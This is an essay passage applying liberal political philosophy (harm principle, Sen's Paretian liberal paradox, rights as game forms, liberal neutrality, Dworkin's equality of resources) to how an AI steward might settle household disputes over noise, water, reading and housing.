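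Beckers and colleagues' approach solves a problem with simply comparing a victim's outcome to what would otherwise have happened. In an example from Tahzib, one man breaks a victim's leg, but if he hadn't, a second man would have broken both. The victim is better off than he would otherwise have been, yet the first man plainly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues allow the test to hold some facts fixed, including the fact that the second man did nothing. The victim would then have had two good legs if the first man hadn't acted, so the broken leg counts as harm. Without such a test, a steward could excuse almost any harm by pointing out that somebody else was about to do worse.

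Using their own definition of harm, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) calculate in *Quantifying Harm* that the first treatment harms 16 per cent of patients and the second 20 per cent, compared with 0 and 10 per cent under Richens and colleagues' definition. The first figure is higher because Beckers and colleagues also compare each treatment with the other, and the second treatment would have cured most of the patients who die under the first. The second is higher because they count everyone the treatment kills, including those the disease would have killed. Richens and colleagues reply that this kind of definition sometimes blames harmless actions and is too hard to compute except in simple models. Both sides agree that the first treatment does less harm, which may be all a doctor needs to know, but a steward deciding how much compensation to award would need to know more.

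Beckers and colleagues also warn against simply adding up harm across people. A policy that harms 1,000 people chosen at random seems very different from one that harms 1,000 people from the same poor minority, even if the total harm is equal. A steward that put every noisy activity next to Noor's flat could keep total harm low and still treat her badly.

More recent work still measures harm against a baseline, but studies cases where the baseline is easier to choose. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies software that helps experts classify things by giving them a set of likely answers. The baseline is the expert deciding alone, so the software does harm when it leads an expert to make a mistake they wouldn't have made alone. The method keeps the average harm below a limit that the user sets. This baseline is attractive for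 a steward that advises one person, because it starts from that person's own judgement. It doesn't help settle a conflict between two neighbours who have each already decided what to do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), which studies what an observer can infer about an AI's harmfulness from its behaviour, also defines harm relative to a baseline decision.

### Where the principle works well

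Many complaints can be settled without resolving a contested right or a debatable baseline. Suppose a housemate asks the steward to stop Noor from praying in her room or going to bed at four in the morning. If Noor is silent, the housemate loses only the satisfaction of having her live differently, so the steward can refuse without considering how strongly the housemate feels. A system that added up preferences would have to count the strength of that feeling, and might side with a sufficiently intolerant housemate.

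Cases of plain coercion are just as easy to settle. If Sam locks Rosa in her room, he harms her under any reasonable list of rights, and the steward should unlock the door. Mill's principle gives the right answer in these cases with very little information. This matters because people can misreport their feelings and a steward can misread them.

Mill further argued that outsiders who interfere in someone's private choices for that person's good will probably do it badly, because even an ordinary person knows far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else does. This argument is weaker against a steward with years of data on someone's sleep and spending, which might predict better than Noor does how she will feel after going to bed at four. But Mill also thought people should be the final judges of their own lives, and more accurate predictions don't remove that reason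 for letting her decide.

The principle also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to interfere. Noor can meet part of it by pointing to Mia's practice and the sleep she loses, but she still has to show that she has a right to quiet. The steward can immediately dismiss a complaint from a neighbour who thinks Mia's scales make the building less respectable, because that neighbour can't identify a harm. This burden helps protect people from a steward that might otherwise regulate everything it can measure.

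In the noise dispute, however, this burden favours Mia, because she can keep playing until Noor proves her case. Mill would probably accept that, since he considered every restraint an evil in itself. Noor could reply that Mia's practice interferes with her evening, so Mia should have to justify it.

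## Protecting choices that belong to one person

When a housemate objects to Noor's bedtime, Mill's principle protects her because the housemate can't point to a harm. A designer could protect her more directly by including bedtime in her private sphere, the set of choices that her preference decides whatever anyone else wants. But the economist Amartya Sen proved that if a rule gives even two people one such choice each, it will sometimes have to override a preference that everybody shares.

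### Sen's theorem

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) begins with the common complaint that majority rule lets a majority decide private matters, such as the colour of someone's walls. Its theorem shows that unanimity can also be illiberal, even though it looks much safer because anyone can block a decision by disagreeing.

It covers rules that choose between whole situations on the basis of how each person ranks them. Sen asked for three things:

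1. Unrestricted preferences: the rule must give an answer whatever rankings people hold.
2. The weak Pareto condition: if everyone prefers one situation to another, the rule never chooses the second while the first is available. This asks less than the Pareto criterion does, because it applies only when everybody gains.
3. Minimal liberty: at least two people are each "decisive" over at least one pair of situations. Someone who is decisive over a pair can rule out whichever of the two they like less, as long as the other is available.

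No rule can meet all three. In Sen's example, two men might read a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it |
| The lewd man | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

The prude would rather read the book himself, even though he would dislike it, than let the lewd man read it. The lewd man would enjoy the book, but he thinks reading it would do the prude even more good.

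What a man reads is normally his own business. So the prude decides between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, and he rules out reading it himself. The lewd man decides between reading it himself and nobody reading it, and he rules out nobody reading it. Only the lewd man reading it remains, but both men would prefer that the prude read it, so the weak Pareto condition rules out this last option too. The three requirements therefore rank the options in a cycle, with the prude reading above the lewd man reading, the lewd man reading above nobody reading, and nobody reading above the prude reading.

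The proof doesn't depend on the book. Take any two people who are each decisive over a pair of situations. If it is the same pair, they clash as soon as they disagree about it. If the two pairs have one situation in common, the book example applies. If they have none in common, call the first person's pair x and y and the second person's z and w, and suppose these are their rankings, best first:

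- First person: w, x, y, z
- Second person: y, z, w, x

The first person's right puts x above y, and the second person's puts z above w. Suppose these two and everyone else in the society prefer w to x and y to z. Then x is above y, y above z, z above w, and w above x, which is another cycle. The rule can't work for these rankings, so it fails the requirement that it work for every set of rankings.

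Suppose the lewd man is reading the book and a steward looks for a Pareto improvement, as it did when it found Rosa and Sam's trade over the piano and the car. It will find that both men would prefer it to take the book from the lewd man, the only one who wants to read it, and make the prude read it instead. A volition-respecting steward is especially prone to this mistake because its task is to give people what they want, and each of these men has preferences about what the other reads.

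Sen concluded that someone with liberal values "may have to eschew his adherence to Pareto optimality" (quoted in Suzumura's collected papers on the problem, *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, 2007). Most replies to Sen try to avoid that conclusion.

### Ignoring meddling preferences

The two men agree only because each has a view about what the other should read. These are meddling preferences, meaning preferences about what another person does within their own private sphere. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin similarly distinguished personal preferences, about what one gets oneself, from external preferences, about what other people should get. He argued that counting external preferences fails to treat people as equals.

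If the steward ignores what each man wants the other to read, the conflict disappears. The prude doesn't want to read the book and the lewd man does, so the lewd man gets it.

Sen's own solution, which Suzumura sets out in detail, is a little gentler. It separates the preferences a person has from the preferences that person wants society to count. Sen calls a person "liberal" if he wants society to count only those of his preferences that are compatible with everyone's preferences about their own private matters. If the prude is a liberal, he is still appalled that the lewd man might read the book, but he doesn't ask the steward to act on that. The preferences the two men want counted are then no longer unanimous, and the lewd man keeps the book. The result is the same if only the lewd man is a liberal. One liberal is always enough to remove the conflict, because one person can break unanimity,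 and he never has to give up the say over his own reading.

Working out which preferences to withhold takes a lot of information about other people. Suzumura allows for someone who merely wishes to be liberal and leaves the calculation to a "well-informed umpire". A steward could be that umpire, although it would still have some discretion. In the example with four situations, the outcome can be x or z, depending on which person is the liberal and how the umpire fills in the rest of the ranking.

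In a 2024 essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith uses the idea of meddling preferences to criticise a picture of AI as an agent that ranks whole worlds by how good they are. The essay imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people who spend their own money on paperclips and stack them in their backyards. Most liberals would consider this no more anyone else's business than stamp collecting or listening to noise music. But an agent that ranks whole worlds has no reason to leave such private choices alone. It will notice that Jim, who watches trashy television while drunk, would get more pleasure from Mozart. A steward told to maximise a household's welfare would notice similar possible improvements for everyone in it.

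Carlsmith doesn't treat boundaries as absolute. Nobody may torture a child in their own living room with the blinds drawn, and the usual justification for intervening is that someone inside is violating another person's boundary. A reasonable default for a steward is therefore to leave a private sphere alone unless someone in it is committing that kind of violation.

Deciding which preferences are meddling is harder than the book example suggests. Dowding and van Hees (2003), in *The Construction of Rights*, point out that the word "meddlesome" already implies that the preference is wrong, and that some such preferences are better described as caring. Most people want their family to care what happens to them. If Noor's sister worries that Noor isn't sleeping, she has a preference about Noor's private life, but a steward that deleted it would keep from Noor something she might want to know.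 The steward can pass the worry on and still let Noor decide what to do about it.

Such awkward preferences may not be rare enough for a designer to ignore. Dowding and van Hees argue that there is nothing odd about the prude and the lewd man, and people who have shared a house will probably agree. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* finds a version of Sen's conflict for another idea of freedom, on which a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. It argues that assuming the troublesome preferences away doesn't easily solve the problem there either. That seems right, because if a woman can go to bed when she likes only because her neighbours aren't nosy, her choice depends on their staying that way.

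So the steward should plan for meddling preferences but not let them affect private choices. This is a good rule, but applying it requires first deciding when something becomes "someone's", which Carlsmith leaves open.

### Trading private choices

The philosopher Allan Gibbard replied to Sen in 1974 that people may bargain their rights away. Karni calls these alienable rights in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*. The prude could promise to read the book if the lewd man promises not to. Both prefer this to what happens if each insists on his right, so on this view liberalism has no reason to forbid the deal.

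Under Gibbard's rule, however, a person's right can lapse without any promise. It lapses if using it would start a chain of moves, by other people's rights or by unanimous preference, that ends in something the person likes no better than the outcome they were avoiding. If the prude insists on not reading, nobody reads the book, and the lewd man can then use his own right to read it. The prude likes that even less than reading it himself, so his right lapses and he gets the book. Gibbard proved that rights with this limit are compatible with the Pareto condition whatever people prefer.

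The rule can give strange results. In another of Gibbard's examples, two neighbours each choose white or yellow for their own bedroom walls. The first prefers white for his own room and the second prefers yellow, whatever the other chooses. But each cares even more about having his favourite colour on the other's walls. If each paints his own room as he likes, the first has white walls and the second yellow. Both would prefer the reverse, so Gibbard's rule gives each man the colour he likes less in his own bedroom. Suzumura finds this "rather hard to swallow".

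The rule also fails under a seemingly harmless correction. Jerry Kelly thought a person should give up a right only if using it would leave them worse off, not merely no better off. Suzumura proved that no rule can respect these corrected rights for every set of preferences, even without the Pareto condition.

A deal the two men actually make is easier to defend than one the steward infers for them, but they still have to keep it that evening. Suppose each man owns a copy of the book, so both can read it, and their preferences are as follows.

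| | The lewd man reads | The lewd man doesn't read |
|---|---|---|
| The prude reads | Worst for the prude, best for the lewd man | Second best for both |
| The prude doesn't read | Third best for both | Best for the prude, worst for the lewd man |

They agree that only the prude will read, but this deal is a prisoner's dilemma. If the lewd man keeps his side, the prude does best by not reading, and if the prude keeps his, the lewd man does best by reading too. If both cheat, they get the same outcome as with no deal, which is third best for both.

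Enforcing the deal requires someone to check that the prude actually reads the book and that the lewd man has no second copy. Sen raised this problem in later work. An AI steward could check this far more easily than a policeman, since a reading app already records every page. But that makes the problem worse, because the deal becomes enforceable through surveillance of both men's private reading.

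Noor's offer to pay Mia for quiet is much less troubling, because Noor can tell whether Mia has kept her word just by listening. A steward could reasonably enforce deals about what passes between two homes, such as noise, and leave deals about what happens inside one home to the people who made them.

Alon Harel and Shmuel Nitzan go further and propose that the two men exchange the rights themselves, so that the lewd man decides whether the prude reads the book and the prude decides whether the lewd man does. This exchange gives them the outcome both prefer. Suzumura objects that each man would be choosing the other's reading to suit his own tastes, which is paternalism rather than liberalism.

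### Private rights that clash with each other

Sen assumed only that two people are each decisive over one pair of situations, which is very little liberty. If Noor may choose her own wall colour when Mia's walls are white, it would be odd to deny her the choice when Mia's are blue. So Gibbard considered a stronger and quite natural right, which makes each person decisive over every pair of situations that differ only in that person's private matter. These rights can conflict with each other even if the steward ignores unanimous preference.

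Suppose two people each own a white shirt and a blue shirt. The conformist wants them to wear the same color, while the non-conformist wants them to wear different colors.

| Situation | Who can rule it out | What that person would rather wear |
|---|---|---|
| Both in white | The non-conformist | Blue |
| Conformist in white, non-conformist in blue | The conformist | Blue |
| Both in blue | The non-conformist | White |
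| Conformist in blue, non-conformist in white | The conformist | White |

For each of the four situations, someone can rule it out by using their right over their own shirt, so a steward that has to respect all these rights has no situation left to choose.

Suzumura calls the problem a "critical loop", a series of changes that each alter one person's private matter, together involve more than one person, and end at the situation where they began. A set of decisive rights works for all preferences only if it contains no such loop, so a designer can check a list of rights before knowing anyone's preferences. The rights in the book example pass this check because they connect the prude reading to nobody reading, and nobody reading to the lewd man reading, but not the lewd man reading to the prude reading. The men's unanimous preference makes that last connection and completes the loop.

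Gibbard also tried a weaker right, which protects a person's preference only if they would hold it whatever the others do. This solves the problem with the shirts, because the conformist has no fixed preference for white or blue. It doesn't solve the problem with the bedroom walls, because each neighbour has a fixed favourite colour and the Pareto condition still rules out the outcome where each gets their own.

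### Rights as permitted moves

The shirts example is odd because in real life both people would get dressed, one would be a little disappointed, and nobody would say that anyone's rights had been violated. Robert Nozick thought Sen was wrong to treat rights as part of society's ranking. On his view, people exercise their rights first, and this fixes some features of the world. If Nozick chooses to live in Massachusetts, society doesn't get to rank situations in which he lives in New York. Social choice deals with what remains, "if there are any choices left to make", in a passage Suzumura quotes.

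Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura developed this idea in a 1992 paper that also appears in Suzumura's collection. They describe rights with a game form, which lists the players, the moves each may make, and the outcome of every combination of moves, but leaves out the players' preferences. A person has a right when they are free to make any of their permitted moves and other people have a duty not to make forbidden ones. For example, someone invited to a party may accept or stay at home, but someone without an invitation may not get in at gunpoint.

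They use the shirts to show what is wrong with defining rights by decisiveness. Suppose neither person knows what the other will wear, and each avoids the shirt that could lead to the outcome he likes least. The conformist least wants to wear white beside someone in blue, so he wears blue. The non-conformist least wants both of them to wear blue, so he wears white. The conformist would now prefer to be in white too, a change that affects only his own shirt, so by Sen's definition the outcome violates his right. Yet he chose the blue shirt himself, and a steward that enforced decisiveness would have to replace it with a white one.

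An act can also violate a person's rights even if he would welcome it. Suppose a Hindu man wants to become a martyr, and would be glad if the state executed him for his religion. The state would still violate his rights by executing him. A steward that treated rights as preferences to satisfy would miss this serious violation.

Sen had a good reason, though, for not reducing rights to the moves a person makes. A man may have a right to a Hindu cremation, but he can't arrange it once he is dead. Gaertner and his co-authors accept this and widen their account to include someone who acts on his behalf and does what he would have chosen. This matters for a steward, which will often act for people who are ill, asleep or out.

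The game form removes the clash between the shirts, because two people can always both make a permitted move. It does not remove Sen's conflict, and its inventors never said it did. When each man has his own copy of the book and is free to read it or not, the prude leaves it shut and the lewd man reads it, though both would have preferred that the prude read it and the lewd man did not. Under Nozick's view, the steward should not interfere, but the two men still end up with an outcome that both like less than another. In effect, Nozick also accepts Sen's conclusion and gives up the Pareto condition in private matters.

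A steward should probably put private choices ahead of Pareto improvements. It can keep a list of private choices and carry out each person's own decision on them without asking what anyone else thinks, then look for Pareto improvements in what is left. This will sometimes leave an outcome that everyone involved would change. They can still change it themselves, and the steward doesn't need to learn what each of them thinks about the other's reading.

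Agreeing on the rights beforehand reduces that loss but doesn't remove it. Suzumura constructs a case in which two people both prefer a system that lets each of them choose his own religion and his own reading. Their choices under that system lead to an outcome that both like less than another available one. *Constitutional and Liberal Rights (1996)* finds that rights agreed in a constitution can lead to a similar paradox, but that such cases will be unlikely and the losses small if the drafters choose well which actions to protect. This fits ordinary experience, in which people seldom care more about a neighbour's bedroom walls than about their own.

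### Rights that everyone can exercise at once

The philosopher Hillel Steiner makes a stricter demand. As Dowding and van Hees explain, he holds that a theory of justice is plausible only if the rights it gives people are compossible, meaning that everyone can exercise them without conflict. A steward needs a list of rights like this before it can identify harms. Steiner gets such rights by treating them as a kind of property. If every object and every place belongs to one person at any time, two people never have authority over the same thing, and neither can exercise a right by using what belongs to the other.

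This works, but compossible rights can easily be unfair. Dowding and van Hees point out that a dictator could make rights compossible by assigning them all to herself. She could also wait for a conflict to arise and then announce which person had the right all along. Steiner's theory has an "Adjudicator" who assigns rights, and a steward that rules on disputes would be in much the same position. If it says only that its rulings never violate anyone's rights, people should want to know whether it decided what those rights were before or after it heard the case.

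Dowding and van Hees also think a theory of rights shouldn't require compossibility. People can have a right to buy tickets for a concert even if more want to go than the hall can hold. Similarly, Ivo and Jun can both have a right to apply for the accessible flat, though only one can live in it. A theory that recognised only rights that everyone can exercise at once would have to define many familiar rights, such as free speech, more narrowly than people understand them. Dowding and van Hees do accept that a right nobody can ever exercise hardly counts as a right.

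The noise dispute is a hard test for all these proposals. The steward must first settle whether Noor's preference is a meddling one. It can ask whether she would still object if the sound stopped at the wall. Suppose that, of the 90 she puts on a quiet evening, 50 is for sleep and 40 is for the satisfaction of knowing that Mia has given up music. A steward that adds up values but ignores meddling preferences would compare Noor's 50 with Mia's 60 and let Mia practise. If it counted Noor's full 90, it would stop her. But once Noor knows how the steward reasons, she has a strong incentive to say that the whole 90 is for sleep. A sound meter in her bedroom could show whether the sound reaches her, but not how much of her complaint is about the noise.

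If the whole 90 is for sleep, Noor isn't meddling. Her preference is about what happens in her own bedroom, just as Mia's is about her own living room. Practice and quiet differ in both women's private lives, so minimal liberty gives neither of them the decision. A game form would work equally well whether or not it included practice among Mia's permitted moves.

Steiner's approach would give Mia everything on her side of the wall between the two homes, including the air, and Noor everything on the other side. This settles who may paint which wall, but not whether Mia may play, because the sound carries into Noor's flat and moving the line a metre either way wouldn't change that. If Mia's property includes the freedom to play and Noor's includes the power to keep her bedroom quiet, the two rights are not compossible, meaning that they can't both be exercised at once.

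The designer therefore also has to decide who controls whether sound may cross the wall between seven and nine in the evening. If Mia does, she may practise in her living room even when the sound disturbs Noor in her bedroom, and if Noor does, she may forbid it. Coase would add that they could trade this right afterwards, if Noor has the money. Both assignments are compossible, and so is one that gives them alternate evenings or lets Mia play on only one night a year. Steiner's requirement excludes only an assignment that promises Mia practice and Noor quiet during the same hours. To choose among the rest, the designer needs another reason, such as who needs those hours more or who was living there first.

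## Staying neutral between ways of life

Whoever decides who controls the sound between seven and nine in the evening needs a reason, and under neutrality that reason can't be that music is better than an early night. Philosophers who defend liberal neutrality say that states, too, may not favour one citizen's "conception of the good", or view of what makes life worth living, over another's. *Justice and human good* quotes Ronald Dworkin as saying that government should "be neutral on the question of the good life", and notes that people often present this neutrality as an extension of religious toleration.

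The opposing view is perfectionism, which allows a state to promote ways of life because they are good. A perfectionist steward could let Mia play because music is valuable. By the same reasoning, it could switch off everyone's television in the evening if it judged television a poor use of time.

### Neutral reasons and neutral effects

In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten (2012) distinguishes neutral reasons from neutral effects. A state's reasons aren't neutral if it aims to make one conception of the good more successful, or if it justifies a policy by judging that conception's worth. Its effects aren't neutral if a policy makes one conception more successful than a suitable baseline would, and the state doesn't help rival conceptions to the same degree. A conception can succeed by attracting more followers or by becoming easier to live by.

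A steward can't achieve neutral effects in the water dispute. Suppose Ana wants her 100 units for an orchard and Ben wants his 40 for a vegetable garden. If each gets 40, Ben has all the water he wants and Ana has 40 per cent of what she wants. To meet the same share of both plans, the steward has to give Ana about 71 units and Ben about 29, so the orchard gets far more water than the garden. The steward can equalise both the amount of water and the share of each plan met only by giving neither of them any water, so every other division favours one way of life on at least one of these measures.

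The same is true of laws that hardly any liberal would give up. Patten points out that boring and unpopular ways of life are less likely to survive when people are free to leave than when they are locked in. Liberals don't think they owe those ways of life compensation.

Neutral reasons are possible, but they can also be found for policies that favour one group. Patten imagines legislators who establish the majority's church because this will make the state look more legitimate, not because they think the church's teachings are true. A steward could similarly give the common room to the largest religious group every weekend because that produces the fewest complaints. The steward would have made no judgement about anyone's religion, but a smaller group that never got the room would be right to call it biased.

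Patten therefore proposes a third standard, neutrality of treatment, under which the state gives rival conceptions equal help, whether or not they then do equally well. A philanthropist can treat two projects equally by giving them the same sum, even if one achieves more with it. A town can treat team sports equally by opening a field to all of them, even if enough people turn up for softball but too few for cricket. For the common room, this suggests an open booking sheet, which seems a good default. The steward would still have to decide what counts as equal help, because two groups can have the same right to book without getting the same number of hours.

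Patten treats neutrality as a strong reason that others can sometimes outweigh. It rests on giving everyone a fair opportunity to pursue the aims they actually have, so it doesn't protect the aim of denying others that opportunity. Sam therefore can't fairly accuse the steward of bias against his idea of a good life when it refuses him the final say over how Rosa lives.

### Why the steward should be neutral

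The political philosopher John Rawls argued that once people have fair shares, it is unfair to tax some of them for things that only others want. In Patten's example, a town spends public money on an expensive lacrosse facility and builds nothing comparable for anyone else, so people who don't care about lacrosse pay for other people's hobby. A steward would do the same if it raised everyone's service charge to build Mia a recording studio.

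Rawls also thought that self-respect requires a secure conviction that one's plans are worth carrying out, and a public ruling that they are second-rate could damage that conviction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the perfectionist reply that people have an interest in living a life that really is worthwhile, not just in believing that it is.

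Charles Larmore based neutrality on respect. People can think and act for reasons, so anyone who coerces them should rely on principles that can also be justified to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the objection that respecting a person doesn't require respecting every view they hold. A government that openly explains why it thinks a view is mistaken might show more respect for people's reason than one that keeps quiet. This would be a good defence of a steward that only argued with Noor about the value of music, but it does little to justify letting the music play whether or not she is persuaded.

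Dworkin based his argument on independence. He accepted that other people's examples and arguments always influence us, but thought this influence should come from millions of people making their own choices, not from a majority imposing its choices on everyone. His argument may apply even more strongly to an AI steward than to a town council, because if one company's steward runs ten thousand buildings, a single designer's idea of a well-spent evening could affect all of them.

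The case for neutrality rests on values that people dispute. *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* reports Larmore's complaint that Mill defended neutral rules by appealing to the controversial ideal of individuality. Patten accepts this, but holds that a neutral policy doesn't need neutral reasons. A country can stay neutral in a war to keep a friend, for example. A designer can likewise say openly that the steward is neutral because the designer values self-government, although this won't persuade someone who values obedience more.

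### Raz's objection

Joseph Raz thought that valuing autonomy does not support this kind of neutrality. Penner, in *Taking Raz Seriously*, quotes his central claim: "Autonomy is valuable only if exercised in pursuit of the good." Raz reasoned that we care about autonomy because we want people to have good lives. People need an adequate range of worthwhile options to have such lives, and bad options add nothing. A government that removes a worthless option, or makes it more expensive, may therefore take nothing of value from anyone.

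Suppose Ana wants 20 of her units for a fountain that sprays an empty concrete yard. If the fountain is worthless and she has plenty of better things to do with water, Raz's argument implies that refusing her those units takes no valuable autonomy from her. He would still have limited what the steward could do, because he accepted a version of the harm principle that allows coercion only to prevent harm, including harm to the person being coerced.

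The objection affects fewer disputes than it might seem. Raz also believed that many good ways of life can't be combined in one lifetime. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a restricted form of neutrality that a perfectionist can accept, in which the state stays neutral between ideals that reason can't rank. Music and sleep are both worthwhile, as are orchards and vegetable gardens. A perfectionist could therefore tell the steward to favour neither Mia's aim nor Noor's, just as Dworkin would.

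Where the two views disagree, Raz probably overstated his case. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, argues that some people need access to bad options to have an adequate range. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* also finds it too strong to say that bad options don't matter to the value of autonomy. For example, someone who has given up drinking may be proud of walking past the wine every week. A steward that quietly cancelled every wine delivery would take that achievement away.

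A steward can also mistake an unfamiliar aim for a worthless one. The sound of the fountain may be the best part of Ana's day. Raz's point is a reason to offer people better options, but a weak reason to take away the ones they have chosen.

### Expensive tastes

Should Ana get more water because her plans need more? Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, discusses the general problem using the example of a rich man writing his will. One of his five children is blind. The others are a playboy with expensive tastes, an aspiring politician, a poet who needs little, and a sculptor who works in costly materials. If he wants to make them equally well off in their own lives, he must leave them different amounts, and the playboy may get much more than the poet. If he wants to give them equal resources, and they already have roughly the same wealth, he may divide the money equally.

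Most people think the blind child has a claim to extra money and the playboy doesn't. But both need more money than the poet to be equally satisfied, so a rule based only on satisfaction can't distinguish their claims. Dworkin thought the politician's and the sculptor's claims fell between those two, and Ana's orchard seems most similar to the sculptor's marble.

A steward that equalised satisfaction, measured as the share of each person's plan that it fulfils, would give Ana about 71 units and Ben about 29. If Ana then planted a second orchard and could use 200 units, she would get about 83 and Ben about 17. Ben would lose about 12 units because Ana had become more ambitious, which would give him a good reason to become more ambitious too.

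Dworkin preferred equality of resources. In his thought experiment, people with equal spending power bid at auction for everything there is to share. The result passes his "envy test" if no one prefers another person's share to their own, as was true when Rosa and Sam divided the estate. The auction makes the value of each person's share reflect what other people give up by not having it, as Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24* explain.

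For Ana and Ben, the procedure is short:

1. Each starts with 50 units.
2. Ben can use only 40, so his last 10 are worth nothing to him. They are worth 10 to Ana.
3. Ben sells them to her at some price between 0 and 10. At a price of 5, Ana has 60 units of water and is 5 poorer, while Ben has 40 units and is 5 richer.
4. Neither would gain from another sale, because every remaining unit is worth 1 to each of them.

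At that price, Ana values her position at 55. She would value Ben's 40 units and his payment at only 45, so she doesn't envy him. Ben values his own position at 45 and could do no better with Ana's, even if he resold at the same price the 20 units he couldn't use.

| Rule | Ana's water | Ben's water | Share of plans met | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal resources, then a sale | 60 | 40 | Ana 60%, Ben 100% | Ana pays Ben up to 10 |
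| Equal satisfaction | about 71 | about 29 | about 71% each | None |

An earlier rule, which gave each person up to half the supply and passed on whatever they left, also ended at 60 and 40, but now Ben gets paid for the 10 units he gives up. Half the supply was his, and if he had to hand over the unused part for nothing, he would get less than an equal share just because he wants less water. Ana might still object that he is making money from water he never wanted. If she has no money, though, the sale won't happen, and the steward will have to choose between wasting the 10 units and taking them from Ben.

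How fair this is to Ana depends on why she needs 100 units. If her pipes leak, she should mend them. If she runs a dialysis machine at home, her need is much more like the blind child's. The case is harder if she didn't choose the need but wouldn't want to lose it, perhaps because she grew up in the orchard and can't imagine living any other way. *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) describes Dworkin's aim as shares that are "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive", meaning they may vary with people's choices but not with the abilities and disadvantages people start with. Ana's love of the orchard is an ambition, but she didn't choose it, much as other people don't choose a disability.

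### Disability and the flat

The case of the flat may seem to show that neutrality fails. Suppose Ivo can't manage stairs and Jun can. A steward that treats them the same ignores the most important fact, and one that takes it into account seems to favour Ivo.

But it doesn't favour his way of life, because Ivo has to get through his front door whether he wants to sing in a choir or watch football. Patten makes a similar point about fire brigades, which a city can provide without bias because people with almost any aims can use them. The steward would breach neutrality if it preferred Ivo because it thought choirs were better than football. The flat is a much bigger problem for equal resources, because even with the same money as Jun, Ivo would still be stuck at the bottom of a staircase.

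Dworkin's answer was to ask what insurance people would buy if they had equal money and faced the same risk of disability, but didn't know who would be disabled. The cover they would typically buy determines what disabled people are owed, and everyone pays the premium through taxes. If one person in a hundred will be unable to climb stairs, and an accessible home costs an extra £20,000, the cover would cost each person £200 before administrative costs, and most people would probably buy it. They would also insure against blindness, but not against developing a taste for plovers' eggs, an example discussed in Pomona College's notes. The insurance test therefore separates disability from taste without anyone having to decide whose life is better.

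On this reasoning, Ivo has a claim to an accessible home and Jun doesn't. If neither can manage stairs, both have that claim. Only one of them can have the flat, so the housing office owes the other something, such as a stairlift.

Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2022) raises two objections. The first is that nobody bought this insurance, so it isn't clear why Ivo should be bound by a choice he never made. The second is that the cover might not meet people's needs. If the help Ivo needed cost £5 million, the premium would be £50,000, and most people would refuse to pay it. Ivo would then get little or nothing, even though his need was greater. The second objection seems more serious because it applies to people with the worst disabilities. A housing office could reduce the problem by guaranteeing a basic minimum and using the insurance test only for help beyond that.

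The test can also be hard to apply. Suppose Noor needs quiet because her hearing is unusually sensitive. Her sensitivity counts against her complaint under one of Feinberg's maxims, but in her favour under Dworkin's approach if most people would pay a little to insure against such a condition. She might then be owed soundproofing, even if Mia may keep playing.

### Principles that people can accept

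Ana and Ben might still disagree about whether equal resources or equal satisfaction is fairer. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that designers shouldn't deal with such disagreements by finding the true moral theory and building it into a machine. No theory so far seems to contain the whole truth. Even if one did, its supporters couldn't expect to convince everyone else by evidence and argument, so they would be imposing it. Gabriel looks instead for principles that people can endorse while continuing to disagree about morality, and suggests three ways to find them:

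- **Overlapping consensus.** People may accept the same rule for different reasons. One neighbour wants quiet after ten because of a baby, another because of evening prayers. Gabriel thinks human rights may have this kind of support worldwide.
- **A veil of ignorance.** In this thought experiment of Rawls's, people choose principles without knowing their own place in society or their own moral beliefs. Gabriel suggests that they might insist on AI that most benefits the worst-off.
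- **Social choice.** People can combine their views by voting, or by a formula that adds them up.

All three have problems in practice. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics that found agreement on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what those principles meant. Companies wrote the largest share of the documents, and people in Africa and South America had little say in them.

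The veil of ignorance can give clearer guidance. If Mia and Noor didn't know which of them they would be, and cared most about whoever did worse, they would prefer alternating evenings to practice every evening or quiet every evening. Alternating would give Mia 30 and Noor 45, while each of the other options leaves one of them with 0. But Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, points out that people can also disagree about what anyone would choose behind the veil, and about why that should bind them. Noor might accept the reasoning and still say she has a right to sleep on the evenings when Mia would practice.

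Robinson also shows why a steward should find out what kind of disagreement it faces. If two people disagree about whether the cinema is open, the steward should look for evidence. If one wants to ski and the other wants to snorkel, it should look for a compromise. If they disagree about whether they ought to give their holiday money to charity, it isn't obvious whether to apply a moral principle, seek a compromise or treat their opinions as evidence of what is right. The water dispute looks like the skiing case at first, but it looks more like the charity case once Ana says that she deserves more.

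Gabriel's later work puts more weight on how people arrive at the principles. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) proposes that the principles should come from a fair process of social deliberation, have people's active endorsement, and vary somewhat with local customs. In *A Matter of Principle?*, a talk based on a paper with Geoffrey Keeling, Gabriel (2025) criticised the aim of making AI helpful, honest and harmless because it gives too little guidance when several parties are involved and neglects the need to justify what an AI does to the people it affects. For a building, that would mean consulting Noor about the rules even if Mia pays for the steward.

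A fair process still has to produce a criterion, and choosing one can't be a purely technical decision. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) gives the example that some societies allocate opportunities by academic performance alone, while others also consider economic disadvantage. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that people's preferences are evidence about what an AI should do but not the final standard, because someone has to separate legitimate differences from preventable harm. Constitutional AI trains a model to revise its answers according to explicit written principles, but someone still has to choose those principles.

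The passages on users' own choices in OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution cover part of neutrality, because they call for the model to respect one person's aims whatever it thinks of them. A steward that followed these passages would not lecture Ana about her fountain, but it would still need a rule for dividing the water between her and Ben.

### The reasons that neutrality rules out

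Neutrality excludes from a ruling any reason that depends on one party's aims being better than the other's, however the steward reached that judgment.
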